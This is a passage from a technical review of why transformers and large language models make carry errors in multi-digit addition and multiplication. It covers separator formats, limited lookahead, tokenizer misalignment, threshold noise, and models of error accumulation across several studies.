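Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a simpler way to make four-by-four-digit multiplication learnable. They trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters on a million problems, with direct answers written highest digit first. In one format, a space separates the digits:

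```
8 3 3 1 * 5 0 1 5 = 4 1 7 7 9 9 6 5
```

With the spaces, the best network got 89% of products right. Without them, accuracy was 1%. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a position used only to compute the next digit. Without spaces, the position that predicts a digit must also represent the digit before it. But spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, which could also explain the higher accuracy, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

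The comparison is also uneven, because Satariyan and colleagues trained three networks with spaces, which reached 89%, 80% and 78%, but only one without, which reached 1%. All four were the same size. They also chose the training problems so that products with many carries were well represented. Even so, the gap between 78% and 1% is too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

The networks learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle ones last. Satariyan and colleagues then examined the activations at the space before each digit. In the middle layers, these activations lie on a ring, and a problem's position on the ring depends on the carry into that column, which ranged from 0 to 30. The researchers compare this to a dial. By the last layer, problems are instead grouped by answer digit.

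To check whether the network uses the dial, they took pairs of problems in which the digit products in a column had the same sum but the carries differed. Suppose the products add up to 24. A carry of 10 makes the total 34 and the digit 4, while a carry of 5 makes the total 29 and the digit 9. If the space holds the carry, copying its activations from the second problem to the first should change the digit from 4 to 9.

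For the thousands column of the best network, this worked in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Changing any other single position at those layers had almost no effect. A broader test covered two networks and various differences between the carries, and the thousands digit changed as predicted in 95% to 100% of cases. The paper does not explain why these figures are higher.

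The results were less neat in other columns. For the ten-thousands digit, the carry first had an effect at the space before the next higher digit, and changing the digit's own space after the fifth layer worked only 15% of the time. The researchers conclude that the network assembles this carry in one place and then moves it to another, but they have not identified the attention heads that move it.

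The swaps also cannot show whether a space holds the carry or the whole column total. The digit products in each pair had the same sum, so replacing the carry would have the same effect as replacing the total. Bai and colleagues' probe also decoded the total, not a separate carry. Either quantity is enough to produce the right digit, so a network can carry correctly without representing the carry separately.

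### Errors from an imprecise carry

The remaining mistakes in Satariyan and colleagues' networks were mostly in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and almost all the wrong digits were off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause this error. If the 31 carries were evenly spaced around the ring, neighbouring values would be less than 12 degrees apart, so a small inaccuracy would be enough to shift the carry by one. But the networks also represent the digits on a circle, where a small error would also produce a neighbouring digit.

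A network can therefore have a working carry mechanism and still make carry errors. Unlike errors caused by a missing case, these errors would not depend on whether one particular group of problems was in the training data, though more training on similar problems might make the mechanism more precise. None of these studies has repeated the Leave-Square-Out test on a network with a known carry mechanism, which would show directly whether the mechanism keeps working inside a gap in the training data.

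*The Shape of Addition* (2026) applies a similar idea to large language models. It treats a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry, and a digit that is one too high as a sign that it added an unneeded carry. This would fit the errors that Bie and colleagues found at column totals of 9 and 10. But the method assumes that wrong digits come mainly from wrong carries, and the digits alone can't confirm that assumption.

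Large models also learned arithmetic under different conditions. Satariyan and colleagues point out that the pretrained models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics were never trained on a format that gives each carry its own position. Long carry chains also didn't make up most of their training data. Some errors of large models clearly have another source. For example, when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave usually had the correct parity.

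## Could carry errors come from limited lookahead, number splitting or random slips?

Carry errors might arise for reasons unrelated to which problems a model was trained on. The model may account for too few of the digits to the right when it writes a digit, it may misalign the numbers because of how its tokenizer splits them, or it may follow a correct procedure but occasionally make a random error.

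### Looking ahead for a carry

A model's lookahead is the number of columns to the right that it takes into account when it writes a digit of the answer. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 633331 + 266667 as an example that needs a long lookahead. From left to right, the columns add up to 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8. The first digit of the answer is 8 without a carry and 9 with one. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, so the first digit depends on the units column. There, 1 + 7 is 8, so no carry starts and the answer is 899,998. If the first number were 633333, the answer would be 900,000. When told to answer directly, ChatGPT 4 was very likely to give 900,000 or another number starting with 9.

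Wang and colleagues tested three models that read one digit at a time. They compared sums in which a carry reaches the first column with sums that have the same run of 9s but no carry. The table gives percent accuracy for each kind of sum.

| Distance from the first column to the deciding column | Mistral-7B (carry / no carry) | Llama-2-7B (carry / no carry) | Gemma-7B (carry / no carry) |
|---|---|---|---|
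| 1 | 99 / 98 | 91 / 98 | 99 / 99 |
| 4 | 30 / 80 | 48 / 44 | 81 / 37 |
| 6 | 20 / 67 | 17 / 12 | 50 / 32 |
| 10 | 18 / 23 | 1 / 0 | 25 / 27 |

If a model could not distinguish the two kinds of sum, it would add the carry equally often in both, and its two accuracies would total at most 100%. At a distance of four columns, they total 110% for Mistral, 92% for Llama and 118% for Gemma, so the models hardly distinguish these sums. Mistral tends to leave the carry out, while Gemma tends to add it.

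The researchers found the attention heads responsible for carries from the next column. As Mistral writes each digit, these heads attend to the two digits one column to the right. Switching off the two most important heads cut Gemma's accuracy on such carries from 99% to 1%, and nearly all the changed answers had the digit that would be correct without the carry. So some pretrained models that read single digits do have a step that passes on a carry, but it works poorly over longer distances. In Mistral, swapping one head's activations between two sums raised the probability of the carried digit by up to 52 percentage points when the carry came from the next column, but by about 2 points when it came from the column after that.

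The researchers then wrote a program that works out whether a carry is due and adjusts the heads' attention to match. Mistral's accuracy rose from 48% to 72% on ten-digit sums and from 3% to 38% on 20-digit sums. This shows that many of the errors came from lacking information about where the carry was. Because the program supplied that information, the experiment doesn't show that Mistral could have found it.

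### A rule that uses only the next column

Baeumel and colleagues propose that models estimate a carry from the next column alone. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in that column, and let $c_{\max}$ be the largest carry it could receive. The estimated carry is then one of two values:

$$\hat{c} \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

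If more than one carry is possible, the model picks one at random. For the first digit of 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry is 1 whether or not the ones digits carry. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the model picks at random. When four numbers are added, the carry from the ones digits can be as high as 3, so tens-digit sums ending in 7, 8 or 9 all leave the next carry uncertain.

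Baeumel and colleagues calculate from this rule that a model should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers, 87.8% with four and 55.5% with ten. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each count. With two numbers, the models scored 94.0%, 92.2% and 98.8%. Their accuracy fell roughly as predicted with more numbers, though it was lower than predicted for eight to ten. The researchers suspect the models had seen few additions this long in training.

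The match is weaker evidence than it appears. The calculation treats every possible digit sum as equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 more often than to any other number. With random digits, the rule is right 95% of the time for two numbers and 85% for four, so Gemma-2-9B does better than it would by following the rule. The steep fall in accuracy comes mostly from the random guessing. A model that saw only the next column but assumed a typical carry into it would get over 90% of carries right even with ten numbers. Limited lookahead alone therefore doesn't explain the size of the fall.

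A more direct test used groups of 100 sums of two three-digit numbers. When the tens digits did not add up to 9, the models got the hundreds digit right 96% to 100% of the time. The other results were:

| Tens digits add up to 9 | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a carry from the units, as in 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Without a carry, as in 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

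The errors occur where the rule predicts, but there are fewer than it predicts. A model that ignored the units couldn't tell these two groups apart, so its accuracies on them would total about 100%. The actual totals are 148%, 143% and 174%. The models rely mainly on the next column but also get some information from the one after it.

Grouping digits into larger tokens moves the difficulty to the boundary between tokens. Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token and got nearly all sums of this size right. With six-digit numbers, a carry has to pass from the second token of the answer to the first. The larger Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right 79% of the time without a carry, 67% when a carry started in the hundreds column and 48% when it started further right.

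Limited lookahead can occur without any training on sums. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition algorithm directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. In all ten sessions, the models added correctly at every tested length up to 30 digits. But they can still make errors, which come from the algorithm's design rather than from missing examples. The algorithm looks at a limited number of columns, so it can fail on a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9. Random tests rarely include such a run.

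*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that a model writing the lowest digit first needs no lookahead, because it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written. If two digits add up to 9, for example, an answer digit of 0 means the column received a carry and passes it on, while a 9 means it received no carry and passes none on.

### Numbers that slip out of line

Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length, and asked for just the answer. They sorted most of the wrong answers into two types. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as misaligned. The test allows shifts of up to ten places and requires the first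 six digits to match, a match that would occur by chance in only about one in 50,000 random answers.

The second type is the close carry error, in which the model carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when it totals 10. A random wrong digit would match this pattern about 2% of the time.

Together, the two types account for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those from GPT-5 and 92.4% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were close carries. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers, so an explanation of carry errors would leave most of their wrong answers unexplained. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B, which mostly missed carries in short sums and misaligned the numbers in long ones.

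The way a tokenizer splits numbers affects these misalignments. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1234567890 into 123, 456, 789 and 0. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also group digits in threes. Their misalignments showed the same three-digit pattern and most often shifted a number by three places, or one full token. Gemini and Gemma, which treat each digit as a separate token, most often shifted a number by one place, which is also one token.

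However, models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so these tokens aren't necessarily safer. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep track of its position in a number, but that tokens of unequal length reduce the benefit.

Newer models have since replaced those in this study, and they may make a different mix of errors. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. Its tests include arithmetic on shorter and longer numbers, and it runs Gemini 3 at both minimal and high reasoning levels. Comparing the two levels can show how much extra reasoning helps, but finding the cause of errors also requires sorting the wrong digits by column.

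### Do close carries fail independently?

A column total of 9 or 10 can arise in four ways. The shares below are for a column in the middle of a long random sum.

| The two digits add up to | Carry-in | Column total | Share of columns | Does the carry out depend on the carry-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 4.5% | No |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 5% | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 5% | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.5% | No |

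About 19% of columns are therefore close carries. A model that looked only one column ahead should fail on the two middle rows and get the other two right. Bie and colleagues report column totals that include the carry-in, so their results combine the rows needed to distinguish limited lookahead from a general difficulty near the threshold.

They propose that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. If a sum has $n$ close carries and no other source of error, its chance of being right is

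$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

A 50-digit sum has about 9.5 close carries. If the error rate per close carry, $p$, is 1%, accuracy on 50-digit sums is $0.99^{9.5}$, or about 91%. Accuracy on 100-digit sums is about 83%. If $p$ is 5%, accuracy on 50-digit sums falls to about 61%.

To test whether errors at close carries are independent, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and excluded wrong answers of other types. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly $i$ right before a mistake is $p(1-p)^i$, where $p$ is the chance of a mistake at each close carry. The researchers chose $p$ to match each model's overall error rate on these sums. The counts often came close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models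 failed at the last close carry less often than predicted.

This suggests that errors are spread along a long sum much as independent slips would be. It doesn't show that one value of $p$ predicts accuracy at other lengths, because the researchers fitted $p$ to sums with the same number of close carries.

### A blurred threshold

*The Shape of Addition* offers a reason for errors near the threshold. It proposes that a model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down to get the carry. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, the potential is

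$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

For the first digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For the first digit of 633331 + 266667, $\Phi$ is 0.99998, just below 1, so the carry is 0. When two numbers are added, the close carries are exactly the cases in which $\Phi$ is between 0.9 and 1.1.

If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly off, the carry is most likely to be wrong when $\Phi$ is near a whole number. In tests of Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers, errors peaked near whole numbers and were rarest about halfway between them. At one digit position examined closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.05 fit the results best. With this $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is 16% when $\Phi$ is 0.05 from a whole number and about 2%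 when it is 0.1 away.

On this account, limited lookahead comes from an imprecise estimate of $\Phi$. Each unit in the next column changes $\Phi$ by 0.1, which is large compared with the typical error, but each unit in the column after that changes it by only 0.01. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and otherwise random digits, a model should get about 68% of sums like 246 + 155 right and about 76% of sums like 256 + 142. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The match is partly luck, because $\sigma$ comes from a different model and task. But an imprecise estimate predicts the partial success that Baeumel and colleagues observed, whereas a strict one-column rule predicts 50%.

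The blur also increased with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. This could explain why accuracy falls so steeply in longer additions without assuming random guessing.

A further experiment supports the paper's assumption that wrong digits come mainly from wrong carries. The researchers used one probe to read the column's digit sum from Qwen3-4B's activations and another to read the carry potential. They got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the probe's digit sum with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined the true digit sum with the probe's carry. The carry is therefore the less reliable part, at least as far as probes can read it.

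The same formula does not describe multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's answers when multiplying two-digit numbers, it fit worse than a constant error rate.

The paper calls this blur "noise", which can mislead. The model always output its most probable token, so the same sum should produce the same mistake each time, even if mistakes look random across many sums. "Noise" here means whatever makes the estimate slightly wrong for particular digits, and its source is unknown.

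### Errors that build up with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the idea that every output token has the same independent chance of being wrong, because it fits their data badly. They assume instead that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For numbers of length $c$, their formula for accuracy is

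$$a = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

Here $r$ is a noise rate and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The functions $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the gamma function and its incomplete form. When $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With $r = 0.004$, close to the value fitted for DeepSeek R1 on addition, Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts accuracy of 92% at 10 digits, 46% at 20 and 14% at 40. If each digit instead had a constant, independent error rate that also gave 46% at 20 digits, accuracy would be 68% at 10 digits and 22% at 40. The formula thus predicts high accuracy on short sums followed by a faster drop.

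They tested it on eight tasks, including addition and multiplication, with about 200,000 prompts to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula described most results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspect this model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when they made the model list the digits, pair them up and carry step by step.

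Misaligned digits could also explain the failure. Bie and colleagues found that misalignment was Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common error, and pairing the digits in a written list should help prevent it. The fit with the set procedure is also hard to interpret, because it gave $q = 0.56$ and the number of competing tokens must be a whole number.

The two papers may be compatible on independence. Bie and colleagues tested it only for close carries, after leaving out other errors, while Raju and Netrapalli modelled the accuracy of whole answers. Neither formula specifies how a model performs each step, and neither do the bounds that Dziri and colleagues derived for error accumulation.

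### Similar problems could produce the same errors

Errors at column totals of 9 and 10 are consistent with a noisy procedure, but a model that compared similar cases could make them too. Suppose it judged whether 4 + 5 plus a possible carry-in produces a carry by comparing the column with similar columns from its training. Some of those, such as 4 + 6, always produce a carry, while others, such as 4 + 4, never do. For 2 + 3, none of the nearby columns produces a carry. A similarity-based method would therefore also be least reliable near the threshold for carrying.

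None of these studies removed problems from the training data, so none can rule out case-based reasoning. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they added problems instead, fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on a mixture of random sums and sums with long runs of 9s, both with and without a carry. After training on runs of up to ten columns, the model got 99.7% of sums right when the carry came from four columns away and 91.7% when it came from ten. Accuracy dropped sharply on runs longer than any in training.

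The fine-tuned model had developed a new attention head that focuses on the column where the carry starts. Switching this head off reduced accuracy to 52% for carries from four columns away but did not affect carries from one or two columns away. The model's lookahead therefore depended on whether it had trained on runs of a similar length. It did not depend on having seen numerically close sums, because the training examples were far too few to provide close neighbours for most sums with such long numbers.

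More training does not always extend lookahead. Quirke and Barez's single-layer network still failed on long carry chains after extra training. Researchers could test whether similar examples affect the remaining slips by listing the close carries that a model repeatedly gets wrong, then retraining it with more or fewer sums containing the same digit pairs. If the errors changed with the number of those sums, that would be evidence of case-based reasoning, even though the errors looked like independent slips.
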